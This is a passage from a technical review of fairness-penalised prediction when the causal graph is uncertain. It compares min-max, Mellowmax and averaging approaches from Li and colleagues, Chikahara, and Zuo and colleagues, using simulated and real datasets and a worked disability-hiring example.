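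A simpler precaution against wrongly directed edges is to list every subset of the variables adjacent to A, instead of applying the rules about v-structures and cycles. This list has coverage as long as A's true parents are all among those variables, even if every arrow in the learned graph is wrong. With k adjacent variables it has 2^k sets, so the earlier example with occupation, qualifications and exercise would have eight instead of five. The precaution does not help if the algorithm has missed a link between A and one of its parents, so it is sensible to also use a lenient threshold for keeping links at A.

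Simulation can show how much to trust the whole procedure. For their student data, Li and colleagues drew one DAG from the learned class, fitted linear equations to it and treated it as the truth. They divided the data into 100 batches and relearned the graph in each. They used this design to compare predictors, but an analyst could use it to count how often the list contains a set that is valid in the chosen DAG. A low count is a clear warning, but a high count is weaker evidence because the simulated data are built to satisfy the method's assumptions.

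Hidden causes need a separate check, in which the analyst can name the most plausible ones and report the bound for several values of Γ. To judge which values are realistic, the analyst can leave out each recorded feature in turn and see how much the odds of A change. If leaving out age changed the odds of disability fourfold, a Γ of 1.5 would be hard to defend for an unrecorded factor that seems just as important.

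## Training a predictor to keep the worst case small

A developer can also use the worst-case unfairness during training. Instead of minimising the prediction error alone, training then minimises

prediction error + λ × max_m U_m

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much extra error to accept for a given reduction in unfairness. This is a min-max problem because training minimizes the total of error and penalty, while the penalty comes from the candidate set with the largest unfairness. Zuo and colleagues used an earlier objective of the same form with a single gap instead of the maximum, which works when the graph determines that gap.

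Suppose the employer's most accurate score is c + 0.5Z, and training can choose any score of the form c + βZ + αA. The gap in average scores is |α| if qualifications affect disability. If disability affects qualifications, the gap is |α − 0.4β|, because the share of qualified applicants is 0.4 lower among disabled applicants. Minimising the mean squared error plus λ times the larger gap gives these scores:

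| λ | Weight on qualifications (β) | Bonus for disability (α) | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Up to λ = 0.05, training only adds a bonus. At that point the two gaps are equal, so a larger bonus would increase the worst-case gap. Reducing it further requires relying less on qualifications, and at λ = 1.1 every applicant gets the same score. If the employer knew the arrow's direction, a bonus of 0 or 0.2, depending on that direction, would remove the gap without lowering the weight on qualifications from 0.5.

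The two published methods that train against a maximum give the model every feature, including A and anything A may affect. Li and colleagues justify this with an example in which A affects two features, X₁ = A + U₁ and X₂ = A + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are noise. The difference X₁ − X₂ equals U₁ − U₂, so it does not depend on A but can still help predict the outcome.

However, the cancellation works only if the graph is known. The data would identify only X₁ – A – X₂, which stands for three graphs. If X₁ causes A and A causes X₂, raising A by 1 lowers X₁ − X₂ by 1. If both arrows are reversed, it raises the difference by 1. No linear predictor that uses either feature has zero effect in all three graphs, so training against the maximum requires a compromise here too.

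### A penalty on individual effects

Li and colleagues describe their training method for an attribute with two values, 0 and 1:

1. For each candidate set m, fit a propensity model. The propensities don't depend on the predictor, so one fit is enough.
2. Convert each person's current prediction into a weighted value. If A = 1, this is the prediction divided by the propensity e_m. If A = 0, it is minus the prediction divided by 1 − e_m. The average of these values estimates the average effect of A under set m.
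3. For each set, fit an effect model that predicts the weighted values from people's features. Its output for person i, τ_im, is that person's estimated effect.
4. Update the predictor to reduce the mean squared error plus λ × max_m (1/N) Σ_i max(|τ_im| − C, 0), where N is the number of people.
5. Return to step 2, because changing the predictor changes the effects.

The constant C is a tolerance. With C = 0.05, a person with an estimated effect of 0.08 in either direction adds 0.03 to the sum, and anyone with an effect of 0.05 or less adds nothing. Li and colleagues include it because forcing every individual effect to zero is usually unrealistic and would make predictions much less accurate.

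The method averages over people before it takes the maximum over sets. Suppose there are two people and C is zero. Under set 1 their effects are 0.2 and 0, and under set 2 they are 0 and 0.2. Both averages are 0.1, so the maximum is 0.1. Taking each person's worst set first and then averaging would give 0.2. The smaller figure is appropriate because only one graph is true and it applies to everybody.

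Penalising individual effects can be much stricter than requiring equal distributions. The admissions process that depends on gender and a coin flip has no interventional unfairness. But if the data recorded the coin flip, every applicant's effect would be 1 or −1, and the penalty would be large.

Step 3 is flawed as published because, in its notation, every effect model takes all of a person's features as inputs, including those that A may affect. For example, if the employer's score has no bonus and c is 0.2, qualified applicants score 0.7 and the others 0.2. Under the empty set every propensity is 0.5, so the weighted values for qualified applicants are 1.4 for those who are disabled and −1.4 for those who are not. Only a third of qualified applicants are disabled, so an effect model that uses qualifications gives −0.47 for them. It gives 0.2 for unqualified applicants, three quarters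 of whom are disabled.

These two figures correctly average to −0.2, but neither is the effect of disability on anyone. The penalty averages their sizes, which gives 0.36 when C is zero. Adding 1 to every score would raise the penalty to 1.16 without changing how disability affects scores. Developers can avoid this problem by giving each effect model only the variables in its own candidate set. For the empty set, the model then gives −0.2 for everyone.

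With that change, the penalty is looser than interventional fairness in one respect, because it depends only on averages. If disability affects qualifications, a bonus of 0.2 makes the estimated effect under the empty set zero, but the employer's interview rates would still differ between disabled and non-disabled applicants.

Step 4 adjusts the predictor by following the gradient, which measures how the total changes with each of the predictor's parameters. The published pseudocode holds the effect models fixed during this step, so their outputs don't depend on the predictor. The penalty therefore has no gradient and cannot influence the update. To fix this, an implementation also has to treat the estimated effects as functions of the current predictions. This is easy for linear effect models, because least squares makes each estimated effect a weighted sum of the predictions.

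### A penalty on whole distributions

Chikahara instead penalises the MMD between the interventional distributions, which also allows A to have more than two values. After fitting the propensities once for each candidate set, training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of 256 people and compute their predictions.
2. Convert each prediction into 128 cosine values, the random Fourier features.
3. For each candidate set, average the cosine values within each group, using the propensity weights.
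4. Add up the squared distances between the groups' average vectors and the mean of those vectors. The sum is U_m.
5. Combine the U_m into one penalty, add λ times the penalty to the prediction error, and update the predictor.

This method needs no effect models. The weights stay fixed and the cosines are smooth functions of the predictions, so the penalty has a usable gradient.

The cosines and the barycenter identity also save time. According to Chikahara, without admissible features, comparing distributions directly takes time on the order of M × N_A² × n², where N_A is the number of groups and n the number of people. The faster version takes time on the order of M × N_A × n × 128. With eight groups, this is 16 times less for a batch of 256 people and 250 times less for 4,000 people at once. A careful direct implementation would narrow the difference by computing the similarity between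 each pair of predictions once and reusing it for every pair of groups. Both versions still take time proportional to M.

Small batches make the U_m noisy, since a batch of 256 has an average of only 32 people in each of eight groups. Training against the exact maximum can therefore switch by chance between sets from one batch to the next.

### Replacing the maximum with Mellowmax

The maximum also causes a problem when two sets tie. In the employer's example, raising the bonus lowers the maximum until α reaches 0.1, then raises it at the same rate. The gradient of the penalty therefore jumps from negative to positive at that point, and training can go back and forth across the best value.

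Chikahara replaces the maximum with Mellowmax, a smooth function that Asadi and Littman (2016) proposed in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about programs that learn by trial and error:

Mellowmax = (1/ω) log[(1/M) Σ_m exp(ωU_m)]

The result approaches the maximum as ω grows and the mean as ω approaches zero. The main experiments in Chikahara's paper use ω = 10.

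Mellowmax never exceeds the maximum, U_max. The sum includes the term exp(ωU_max), and none of its M terms is larger, so it lies between exp(ωU_max) and M exp(ωU_max). Dividing by M, taking the logarithm and dividing by ω gives

U_max − log(M)/ω ≤ Mellowmax ≤ U_max

For M = 64 and ω = 10, Mellowmax can fall short of the maximum by up to 0.42. It is never below the mean, so the shortfall is smaller when all the U_m are small, but it can still be a large fraction of the maximum. For two sets with U_m of 0.02 and 0.10, Mellowmax is 0.068, which is nearer to the mean of 0.06 than to the maximum. If one set has a U_m of 0.30 and 63 others have 0.02, Mellowmax is only 0.042.

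The proof that the maximum is an upper limit on the true unfairness doesn't apply to Mellowmax, so anyone who trains a predictor with Mellowmax has to audit it afterwards with the exact maximum.

During training, the important question is how much influence each set has. Asadi and Littman show that the gradient gives U_m a weight of

exp(ωU_m) / Σ_k exp(ωU_k)

The exact maximum would give all the weight to the worst set. Mellowmax gives it a weight of 0.69 in the example with two sets, but only 0.21 in the example with 64. Adding harmless sets to the list therefore weakens the pressure to reduce the worst value. A larger ω counteracts this. At ω = 100, the worst of the 64 sets gets almost all the weight.

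How large ω needs to be depends on the scale of the U_m. The printed formula omits the scaling factor for the cosines. If the code omits it too, setting ω to 10 is like setting it to 640 with correctly scaled values, and Mellowmax is close to the maximum in both examples. Adjusting λ compensates for the size of the penalty but not for this change in the weights.

The Boltzmann softmax, which averages the U_m with the same exponential weights, is more familiar than mellowmax but riskier, because raising one of the lower values can reduce the average. Training could then lower the penalty by making the predictor less fair under one of the sets. Mellowmax never falls when a U_m rises. Asadi and Littman also prove that it never changes by more than the largest change in any of its inputs, which limits the effect of noise.

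On linear data, Chikahara compared Mellowmax at ω = 2, 10 and 100 with the exact maximum. Mellowmax consistently gave a lower prediction error, and the value of ω made little difference. The lower error at ω = 2 could reflect a milder penalty. At ω = 100 the penalty should be close to the maximum, so the lower error there supports Chikahara's explanation that smooth gradients make training more stable. If the code scales the U_m correctly, these results also suggest that whether the penalty was near the mean or near the maximum hardly mattered on these data.

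### Results on simulated data

Li and colleagues simulated linear data on 10 to 40 variables and picked two at random as the sensitive attribute and the outcome. They trained each predictor on 80% of 1,000 records and tested it on the rest. For the lower of two noise levels, the table shows the predictions' average root mean squared error and the average unfairness, using Li and colleagues' own root mean squared measure of unfairness.

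| Method | Error, 10 variables | Unfairness, 10 variables | Error, 40 variables | Unfairness, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no penalty | 0.576 | 0.195 | 0.538 | 0.067 |
| All features except A, no penalty | 0.587 | 0.150 | 0.540 | 0.043 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.040 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.623 | 0.119 | 0.606 | 0.036 |

With 10 variables, the penalty reduced unfairness by 39% and raised the error by 8%, compared with the predictor that used all features freely. Dropping A achieved more than half of that reduction with almost no loss of accuracy. With 40 variables at the higher noise level, unfairness was 0.041 after dropping A and 0.038 with the penalty.

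The results vary widely between datasets. With 10 variables, the average unfairness is 0.119 with a penalty (standard deviation 0.175) and 0.195 without one (standard deviation 0.232). A and the outcome are chosen at random, which probably explains much of this variation, because A has little influence in some graphs. The difference between the methods could still be reliable if one is slightly fairer on almost every dataset, but the paper does not report the difference between the methods on each dataset or the number of datasets.

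Li and colleagues say that their method has lower error and unfairness than Zuo and colleagues' method in every setting. But in their own results for 30 variables and low noise, their method has the higher error, 0.597 compared with 0.589.

Another experiment varied the number of parents that A has in the true graph. Compared with dropping A, the method reduced unfairness by 44% when A had no parents (from 0.063 to 0.035), but by only 14% with two parents (from 0.111 to 0.096) and 20% with four (from 0.129 to 0.103). The reduction was largest where one might expect the maximum to help least, since the empty set is enough when A has no parents. Errors in the learned graph may have hidden some of the benefit in the other cases, because A's parents are harder to find when there are more of them.

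Chikahara's simulations used 20 datasets of 5,000 records for each setting, with three variables in each group. The variables in the sensitive group were binary, so A had eight values. The table shows results for 15 groups on linear data, from sparse graphs and graphs with about twice as many links. Unfairness is the MMD computed with the true equations.

| Method | Error, sparse | Unfairness, sparse | Error, dense | Unfairness, dense |
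|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no penalty | 0.554 | 0.081 | 0.492 | 0.061 |
| All features except A, no penalty | 0.793 | 0.046 | 0.928 | 0.023 |
| All features except definite effects of A, no penalty | 0.699 | 0.033 | 0.504 | 0.026 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.671 | 0.040 | 0.503 | 0.302 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.767 | 0.044 |
| Chikahara | 0.669 | 0.020 | 0.498 | 0.020 |

On sparse graphs with 15 groups, Chikahara's method was fairer than Li and colleagues' by 0.032. Given the published standard deviations of 0.036 and 0.052, this difference is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent. With 5 and 10 groups, the differences were 0.009 and 0.016, or about 0.4 and 1.0 standard errors. The evidence that Chikahara's method is fairer is therefore moderate with 15 groups and weak with fewer. On dense graphs, its advantage over dropping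 the definite effects of A was only 0.006, or about 1.6 standard errors.

The comparison also favours the newer method. Chikahara used validation data to choose λ for that method from 11 values between 0 and 20, but left λ for Li and colleagues' method at the default in the public code. Li and colleagues' formulas assume an attribute with two values, and Chikahara's paper does not explain how the comparison handled an attribute with eight. Errors in the learned graphs cannot fully explain the difference in accuracy. With the true CPDAG and 5 groups, the two methods were about equally fair, but their prediction errors were 0.869 and 0.596.

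The methods had less unfairness to remove on nonlinear data. With 10 and 15 groups, even the predictor with no penalty had an unfairness of only 0.026 and 0.021. A further test used different nonlinear functions and 30 variables. With six variables per group, Chikahara's method had an unfairness of 0.012, compared with 0.048 for dropping A and 0.262 for using all features freely. With two variables per group, dropping A was as fair as the penalty, at 0.012, but less accurate, with an error of 0.605 compared with 0.475.

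### Results on real data

Li and colleagues also tested their method on COMPAS, Adult and OULAD. Each cell shows the prediction error followed by the unfairness:

| Dataset | All features, no penalty | Zuo and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.256 / 0.273 | 0.235 / 0.190 | 0.219 / 0.179 |
| Adult | 0.433 / 0.506 | 0.413 / 0.155 | 0.375 / 0.171 |
| OULAD | 0.502 / 0.088 | 0.499 / 0.027 | 0.491 / 0.024 |

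On COMPAS and Adult, both penalised predictors were clearly more accurate than the one without a penalty. This is odd, because a penalty cannot improve the fit to the training data, all else equal. It can improve predictions for new people by reducing overfitting, but that effect seems too small here. Li and colleagues divided Adult into 100 batches, each with about 390 training records. With that many records, overfitting would add only about 4% to the squared error of a linear model with 14 inputs, but the squared error was 25% lower with their penalty than without one. The predictors therefore probably differed in some other way, such as model type or training length, which may also have affected the unfairness figures.

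COMPAS and Adult each have only one candidate set, so taking the maximum has no effect on them. The two penalised methods still differ in unfairness by 6% on COMPAS and 10% on Adult, in opposite directions. On OULAD, where disability can have causes, Li and colleagues' method has 11% lower unfairness. Other differences between the methods could easily produce a gap that size, so this isn't evidence that the maximum helped.

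Chikahara used Adult, OULAD and German credit, which classifies 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. The sensitive attributes were gender and race in Adult, gender and age in German credit, and disability in OULAD. Each cell gives the area under the curve (AUC), followed by the unfairness. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

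| Dataset | All features, no penalty | Zuo and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Chikahara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.874 / 0.030 | 0.812 / 0.015 | 0.764 / 0.015 | 0.829 / 0.014 |
| German credit | 0.762 / 0.173 | 0.756 / 0.082 | 0.750 / 0.151 | 0.760 / 0.065 |
| OULAD | 0.697 / 0.061 | 0.641 / 0.005 | 0.639 / 0.003 | 0.660 / 0.001 |

Here the predictor without a penalty has the highest AUC on every dataset, as expected. The German credit result looks the most impressive, with 62% less unfairness and almost no loss of AUC, though it doesn't show that taking a maximum over candidate sets is useful, because nothing else in the data can cause gender or age. Chikahara's method cannot yet use background knowledge to direct edges, so its candidate sets may even include some that we could rule out by common sense.

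OULAD is again the more relevant test. All its groups contain one variable, so grouping gives Chikahara's method no advantage, and the comparison with Li and colleagues mainly reflects how each method trains the predictor. The newer method was fairer and more accurate, though λ was again tuned unequally. Dropping disability from the inputs reduced unfairness from 0.061 to 0.004, which is 95% of the improvement the penalty achieved. In Li and colleagues' experiment, dropping it reduced unfairness to 0.031, which is 89% of the penalty's improvement.

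All the unfairness figures for real data depend on an assumed graph. Li and colleagues used their random draw from the learned class, and Chikahara took graphs from earlier papers, where they had been based on domain knowledge or causal discovery. The standard deviations don't include uncertainty about the graph, and a different graph could change the ranking of the methods.

Neither paper reports the exact maximum over the candidate sets for its trained predictors, although training is supposed to reduce it and measuring it does not require choosing a single graph. It would also help to train the same model twice, tuning λ the same way, once against the maximum and once against a single candidate set. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from considering several graphs and how much from having a fairness penalty at all.

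## What the caution costs in accuracy

A penalised predictor's error combines two costs. Fairness has a cost of its own, which the developer would pay even with full knowledge of the causal graph. Not knowing the graph adds a second cost. To separate them, fix a tolerance t for unfairness and let

- E_free be the lowest possible error with no fairness requirement
- E_true be the lowest error with unfairness of at most t in the true graph
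- E_all be the lowest error with unfairness of at most t under every candidate set.

Then

cost of fairness = E_true − E_free

cost of not knowing the graph = E_all − E_true

If the list of candidate graphs includes the true one, neither loss of accuracy can be negative, because each step only adds requirements. In practice, errors in the learned graph cause a third loss.

### Both costs in the disability example

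Suppose an applicant's true chance of doing well in the job is 0.2 + 0.5Z, so it is 70% for qualified applicants and 20% for the others. The employer can use any score of the form c + βZ + αA, and we measure unfairness by the gap in average scores. Let k = 0.5 − β be the weight on qualifications that the score gives up. With the best choice of c, the mean squared error exceeds its minimum by the variance of αA − kZ:

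extra error = 0.24k² + 0.25α² + 0.2kα

Here 0.24 and 0.25 are the variances of Z and A, and the last term comes from their covariance of −0.1.

If Z causes A, the gap is |α|. The most accurate score already has α = 0, so making it fair adds no error. If A causes Z, the gap is |α − 0.4β|, which is zero when α = 0.2 − 0.4k. The extra error is then 0.01 + 0.2k², which is smallest at k = 0. The best fair score therefore keeps its full weight on qualifications and adds a bonus of 0.2, which raises the error by 0.01.

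Exact fairness under both graphs requires α = 0 and β = 0, so every applicant gets the same score. This raises the mean squared error by 0.24 × 0.5² = 0.06, from 0.19 for the most accurate score to 0.25, an increase of almost a third. Even the most accurate score has some error because the outcome is uncertain when an applicant's qualifications are known.

With a tolerance t below 0.2, the score needs α = 0.2 − t − 0.4k to satisfy the graph where A causes Z, and the extra error becomes 0.25(0.2 − t)² + 0.2k². The other graph requires α to be at most t. This has no effect while t is at least 0.1, but for a smaller t it forces k up to 0.5 − 5t. The extra error for t ≤ 0.1 is therefore

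0.25(0.2 − t)² + 0.2(0.5 − 5t)²

| Tolerance t | Z known to cause A | A known to cause Z | Direction unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error rises fastest as the tolerance approaches zero. Tightening the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.0025 to the error, going from 0.1 to 0.05 adds about 0.016, and going from 0.05 to zero adds about 0.042. Limiting the gap to 0.1 raises an employer's mean squared error by about 1%, and if A causes Z, none of that increase is due to not knowing the direction.

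At zero tolerance, letting the employer set a separate score for each combination of A and Z reduces the extra error only from 0.06 to 0.058. Both average gaps are zero under the resulting score, but non-disabled applicants with qualifications receive 0.48 while those without receive 0.58, which no employer could defend to a qualified applicant.

Squared error can also exaggerate what the employer loses. At every tolerance above zero, the best score of the original form still ranks all qualified applicants above all unqualified ones. An employer that interviews the top 60% would pick the same people as before, so the gap in interview rates would not change. If only the ranking matters, both accuracy and unfairness should be measured on the interview decisions.

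Requiring equal score distributions instead of equal averages reduces accuracy further, even when the graph is known. If A causes Z and the employer doesn't randomise, only a constant score gives disabled and non-disabled applicants the same distribution, with an accuracy loss of 0.06. Randomising reduces the loss to 0.025, but a lottery then moves half of the qualified non-disabled applicants and two thirds of the unqualified disabled applicants to a middle score of 0.45.

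### The cost of fairness when the causal model is known

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derive the cost of exact counterfactual fairness, the standard for individuals. They assume that A is independent of the hidden factors U behind a person's other features, and that U can be worked out from those features and A. The most accurate fair predictor then averages two unconstrained predictions, one for the person as they are and one for the same person with the other value of A. The weights are the population shares of the two values. For squared error, the cost is

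Var(A) × E_U[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²]

The loss in accuracy thus depends on how strongly A affects the outcome. The employer's loss of 0.01 has a similar form, 0.25 × 0.2², but uses the square of the average effect instead of the average squared effect. Requiring fairness to individuals reduces accuracy at least as much as requiring equal averages, because effects on different people cannot cancel out.

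Zhou and colleagues also bound the harm from errors in estimating the counterfactual features. If the estimates are off by at most ε, and the prediction changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, unfairness is at most Lε. The bound on the extra squared error also shrinks to zero with ε. These bounds are reassuring when errors in the causal model are small, but a reversed arrow is a large error that can change an applicant's counterfactual qualifications from 0 to 1.

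These calculations treat the recorded outcomes as accurate and representative. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) shows that a fair predictor can look less accurate just because the data are biased. Suppose the association between A and the outcome arises because people's features affected who entered the dataset. The counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest error on those data is then the most accurate predictor in the unselected population. The same holds if selection depended on the outcome, provided the outcome is as common in the dataset as in the unselected population. But such selection also violates an assumption used to learn the graph, so the candidate sets may be wrong.

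### Disagreement matters more than the number of sets

Each candidate set m implies a drop d_m in the share of qualified applicants when an intervention makes everyone disabled. The gap in average scores under that set is |α − d_m β|. For any score, this gap is largest at either the smallest or the largest d_m, which are 0 and 0.4 in the employer's example. So adding 62 sets with values in between would raise M from 2 to 64 without changing any accuracy loss in the table.

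Caution loses much less accuracy when the sets disagree less. If all 64 sets gave a drop between 0.15 and 0.25, the loss at a tolerance of 0.05 would be about 0.0014 instead of 0.018. Exact fairness would still force a constant score, because no non-zero β is exactly fair for two different values of d_m.

Extra features give a predictor more freedom to meet the fairness constraints. Requiring equal averages under one set puts one linear equation on the weights of a linear predictor, so a predictor with ten weights can satisfy three such equations and still have seven free dimensions. Each further set whose equation does not follow from the earlier ones removes another dimension, though features that A cannot affect in any graph remain usable however many sets are listed. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, show the same problem for counterfactual fairness, where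 each additional causal model adds constraints and in the limit only constant predictors are fair in all of them. They therefore require fairness only to within a tolerance.

Denser graphs do not always produce longer lists. In Chikahara's simulations, the average M fell as the average number of links per variable rose from two to four, although M reached 64 in some of the densest graphs.

The table shows the prediction error of Chikahara's method on linear data with no penalty, with the penalty and the true equivalence class, and with the penalty and a learned class.

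| Graphs | No penalty | Penalty, true class | Penalty, learned class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 5 groups | 0.523 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| Sparse, 10 groups | 0.483 | 0.582 | 0.660 |
| Sparse, 15 groups | 0.554 | 0.629 | 0.669 |
| Dense, 10 groups | 0.470 | 0.541 | 0.550 |
| Dense, 15 groups | 0.492 | 0.511 | 0.498 |

With learned graphs and 10 groups, the penalty raised the error by 37% on sparse graphs and 17% on dense ones. With 15 groups, the increases were 21% and 1%. Having fewer candidate sets may have kept the increases smaller on dense graphs, but those graphs also had less unfairness to remove. With 10 groups and no penalty, unfairness was 0.229 on sparse graphs and 0.099 on dense ones. Chikahara does not break the results down by M, so we can't tell from them how the increase in error changes as the list grows.

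On the dense graphs with 10 groups, the method reduced unfairness to 0.040. Li and colleagues' method had a higher error (0.669) and more unfairness (0.077), and Zuo and colleagues' method was worse on both, at 0.689 and 0.124. Dropping the definite effects of A came much closer to the method's results, with an error of 0.571 and an unfairness of 0.047.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much graph errors add to the increase in error. On sparse graphs, using the true class removed 35% to 44% of that increase. Only the difference with 10 groups is clearly larger than the noise, at about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The rest of the increase comes from the combined effect of enforcing fairness and ambiguity within the true class.

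### Why the published comparisons do not separate the costs

Trade-off curves show how error and unfairness change as the developer adjusts the penalty weight λ. Chikahara varied λ from 0 to 200 on linear data, and unfairness fell as error rose. Li and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 and the individual tolerance C from 0 to 0.2, with 10 to 40 variables. A larger λ reduced unfairness and raised error, while a larger C did the opposite. These curves help a developer choose a setting, but they show only the total loss of accuracy, not how much of it comes from caution about the graph. Measuring that part would require a second curve for the same learner with the one correct adjustment set.

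Russell and colleagues come close to such a comparison. They predicted the first-year grades of US law students while limiting unfairness under two causal models at once, and error rose as they allowed less unfairness. In a second experiment, their predictors of reoffending were still clearly more accurate than a constant prediction under strict settings. But Russell and colleagues did not train the same predictors against each causal model alone.

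Both papers that train against a maximum over adjustment sets include a baseline called "Oracle", but it does not fill this gap. It is given the true graph and uses only the features that are not descendants of A. Zuo and colleagues prove that such a predictor is interventionally fair, though they note that ignoring the descendants noticeably reduces accuracy. A learner with the correct adjustment set could keep the descendants and correct for the effect of A.

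In the employer's example, if A causes Z, knowing the graph reduces the accuracy loss by 0.05. Exact fairness loses 0.06 when the direction is unknown, while the best score with equal averages loses 0.01. Comparison with the Oracle is misleading here because the Oracle drops both features and gives everyone the same score, which also loses 0.06, so knowing the graph appears to bring no benefit.

In Chikahara's sparse linear data with 10 groups, the Oracle has an error of 0.977, compared with 0.660 for the method that has to learn the graph. On the German credit data, the Oracle's AUC is 0.582, compared with 0.760. These results show that dropping every descendant substantially reduces accuracy, but they don't measure how much ambiguity about the graph reduces it.

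The Oracle's error is still a useful upper limit on the best error under exact fairness for a learner that knows the graph, sampling error aside, because that learner can always drop the descendants. In Li and colleagues' data with 40 variables and low noise, the error was 0.538 with no penalty, 0.578 for the Oracle and 0.606 for their method. Exact fairness with a known graph would therefore have added at most 0.040 to the error, while their method added 0.068 and still had some unfairness. At least 0.028 of that increase came from not knowing the graph, including errors in the learned one, or from imperfect training. These are only rough estimates because the standard deviations are around 0.2.

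A developer can measure on real data how much not knowing the graph increases prediction error, because the error can be calculated without the graph. The developer trains one predictor against each candidate set alone and one against the maximum, adjusting λ so that each just meets the same tolerance. If the list has coverage, a fully informed developer would have trained one of the single-set predictors. The increase in error therefore lies between the smallest and largest differences between the error of the predictor trained against the maximum and those of the single-set predictors. For the employer, it is between 0.05 and 0.06 at zero tolerance, and between about 0.012 and 0.018 at a tolerance of 0.05. Neither Li and colleagues nor Chikahara reports this comparison.

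### Which knowledge is worth buying

More knowledge of the causal graph can improve both accuracy and fairness. Li and colleagues supplied up to half of the true arrows as background knowledge, and both the error and the unfairness of their method fell. The same happened with Zuo and colleagues' method. Methods that drop features became fairer but less accurate, because the extra arrows left them with fewer features to use.

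In the employer's example, resolving the ambiguity reduces both the extra error and the gap. With λ = 0.5 and the direction unknown, training produces an extra error of 0.014 and a gap of 0.06. If the employer learns that A causes Z and keeps the same λ, the extra error falls to 0.01 and the gap to zero. If the employer learns instead that Z causes A, both fall to zero. In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, part of the improvement came from correcting errors in the learned graph.

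Knowing the direction of the undirected edges at A helps most, because only A's parents determine the candidate sets. An arrow elsewhere helps only if it rules out some combination of parents. In the earlier example with occupation, qualifications and exercise, an arrow at A removed three of the five sets, while an arrow elsewhere removed one. Li and colleagues picked their arrows at random from graphs with twice as many links as variables. In such a graph, on average, one arrow in five touches A if there are 10 variables, and one in 20 if there are 40. An expert who concentrated on A could probably achieve the same improvement with far fewer arrows.

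If reversing an edge at A hardly changes U_m, it is not worth paying to learn the edge's direction. The developer can estimate in advance how much an answer would help by training against only the sets that would remain and recording how much the error falls. For the employer, learning the direction would reduce the error by at least 0.05 at zero tolerance but by at most 0.0025 at a tolerance of 0.1, so paying for an investigation makes more sense when the standard is strict.

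For disability, the employer may only need to know when each applicant became disabled. If applicants report this date, the employer can compare it with when they finished their education. If some became disabled before finishing their education and others after, the graph needs separate variables for early and late disability.

### When the correction is itself unfair

The employer gives up more than accuracy. At a tolerance of 0.1, the best score includes a bonus of 0.1, which corrects only half of the disadvantage if A causes Z. If Z causes A, the bonus creates a new unfairness, since two qualified applicants with the same 70% chance of doing well would get different scores solely because one is disabled.

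Minimising the maximum gap treats creating an unfairness and leaving one uncorrected as equally bad. It selects a score that is sure to have a gap of 0.1, in an unknown direction, over one that may have a gap of 0.2 or none. Someone who thinks creating an unfairness is worse could reasonably refuse the bonus, while someone who thinks disabled people have already carried enough of the burden could want a larger one.

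Zero tolerance avoids both wrongs by giving everyone the same score, but the employer then has to choose at random. Half of the people it picks would do well in the job, compared with 70% if it picked only qualified applicants. Qualified disabled applicants would also lose the advantage of their qualifications.

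## Averaging, dropping features and other ways to handle an uncertain graph

Taking the maximum is one way to handle an uncertain graph. The employer could instead average over the possible graphs, score applicants only on features that disability cannot affect, ask experts for a list of causal models, or answer a narrower question that requires knowing less of the graph.

### Averaging over graphs

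When the data do not identify the effect of A, Zuo and colleagues penalise the average unfairness over the possible MPDAGs. Suppose the employer's score has a weight of 0.5 on qualifications and a bonus α between 0 and 0.2. The gap is α if qualifications affect disability and 0.2 − α if disability affects qualifications, so the average is

(α + 0.2 − α) / 2 = 0.1

whatever the bonus. The maximum, by contrast, is 0.2 at either end of the range and 0.1 in the middle. The average cannot distinguish a score that may have a gap of 0.2 or none from a score that is certain to have a gap of 0.1.

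Training against the average gap therefore leaves the bonus unused and lowers the weight on qualifications instead. Reducing the worst-case gap to 0.1 this way requires halving that weight, which adds 0.015 to the mean squared error. A bonus of 0.1 gives the same worst-case gap and adds only 0.0025 to the error. But halving the weight reduces the average gap to 0.05, while the bonus leaves it at 0.1. Squaring the gaps before averaging would break the tie between bonuses, and if the two graphs are weighted equally, the bonus that minimizes the average squared gap is also 0.1.

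The case for averaging is stronger when the employer has real evidence about the graph. Let p be the probability that disability affects qualifications. The expected gap is then

p(0.2 − α) + (1 − p)α = 0.2p + (1 − 2p)α

The expected gap is smallest with no bonus if p is below one half, and with the full bonus of 0.2 if p is above one half. With p = 0.1, a score without a bonus has an expected gap of 0.02, while the bonus that minimises the maximum gap creates a gap of 0.1 for certain. An employer who believes the 10% figure would struggle to defend that bonus. Averaging also prevents one implausible graph from determining the result and avoids the upward bias of an estimated maximum.

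The weakness of averaging is that the data cannot determine the graphs' probabilities, because graphs in the same equivalence class fit the data equally well. Equal weights are not fully neutral either, because they can make the average depend on features the score does not use. Suppose the employer's data include two more features, V and W, and the learned graph is the undirected chain A – Z – V – W. The class has four graphs, one for each choice of the variable at which the arrows start, and A causes Z in only one of them. For the score without a bonus, which uses neither V nor W, the average gap over the four graphs is 0.05, half of what it would be if V and W had not been recorded. The average over A's two possible parent sets is still 0.1.

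An average also sets no useful limit on the true unfairness. If one of 64 candidate sets gives a gap of 0.32 and the others give zero, the average is 0.005.

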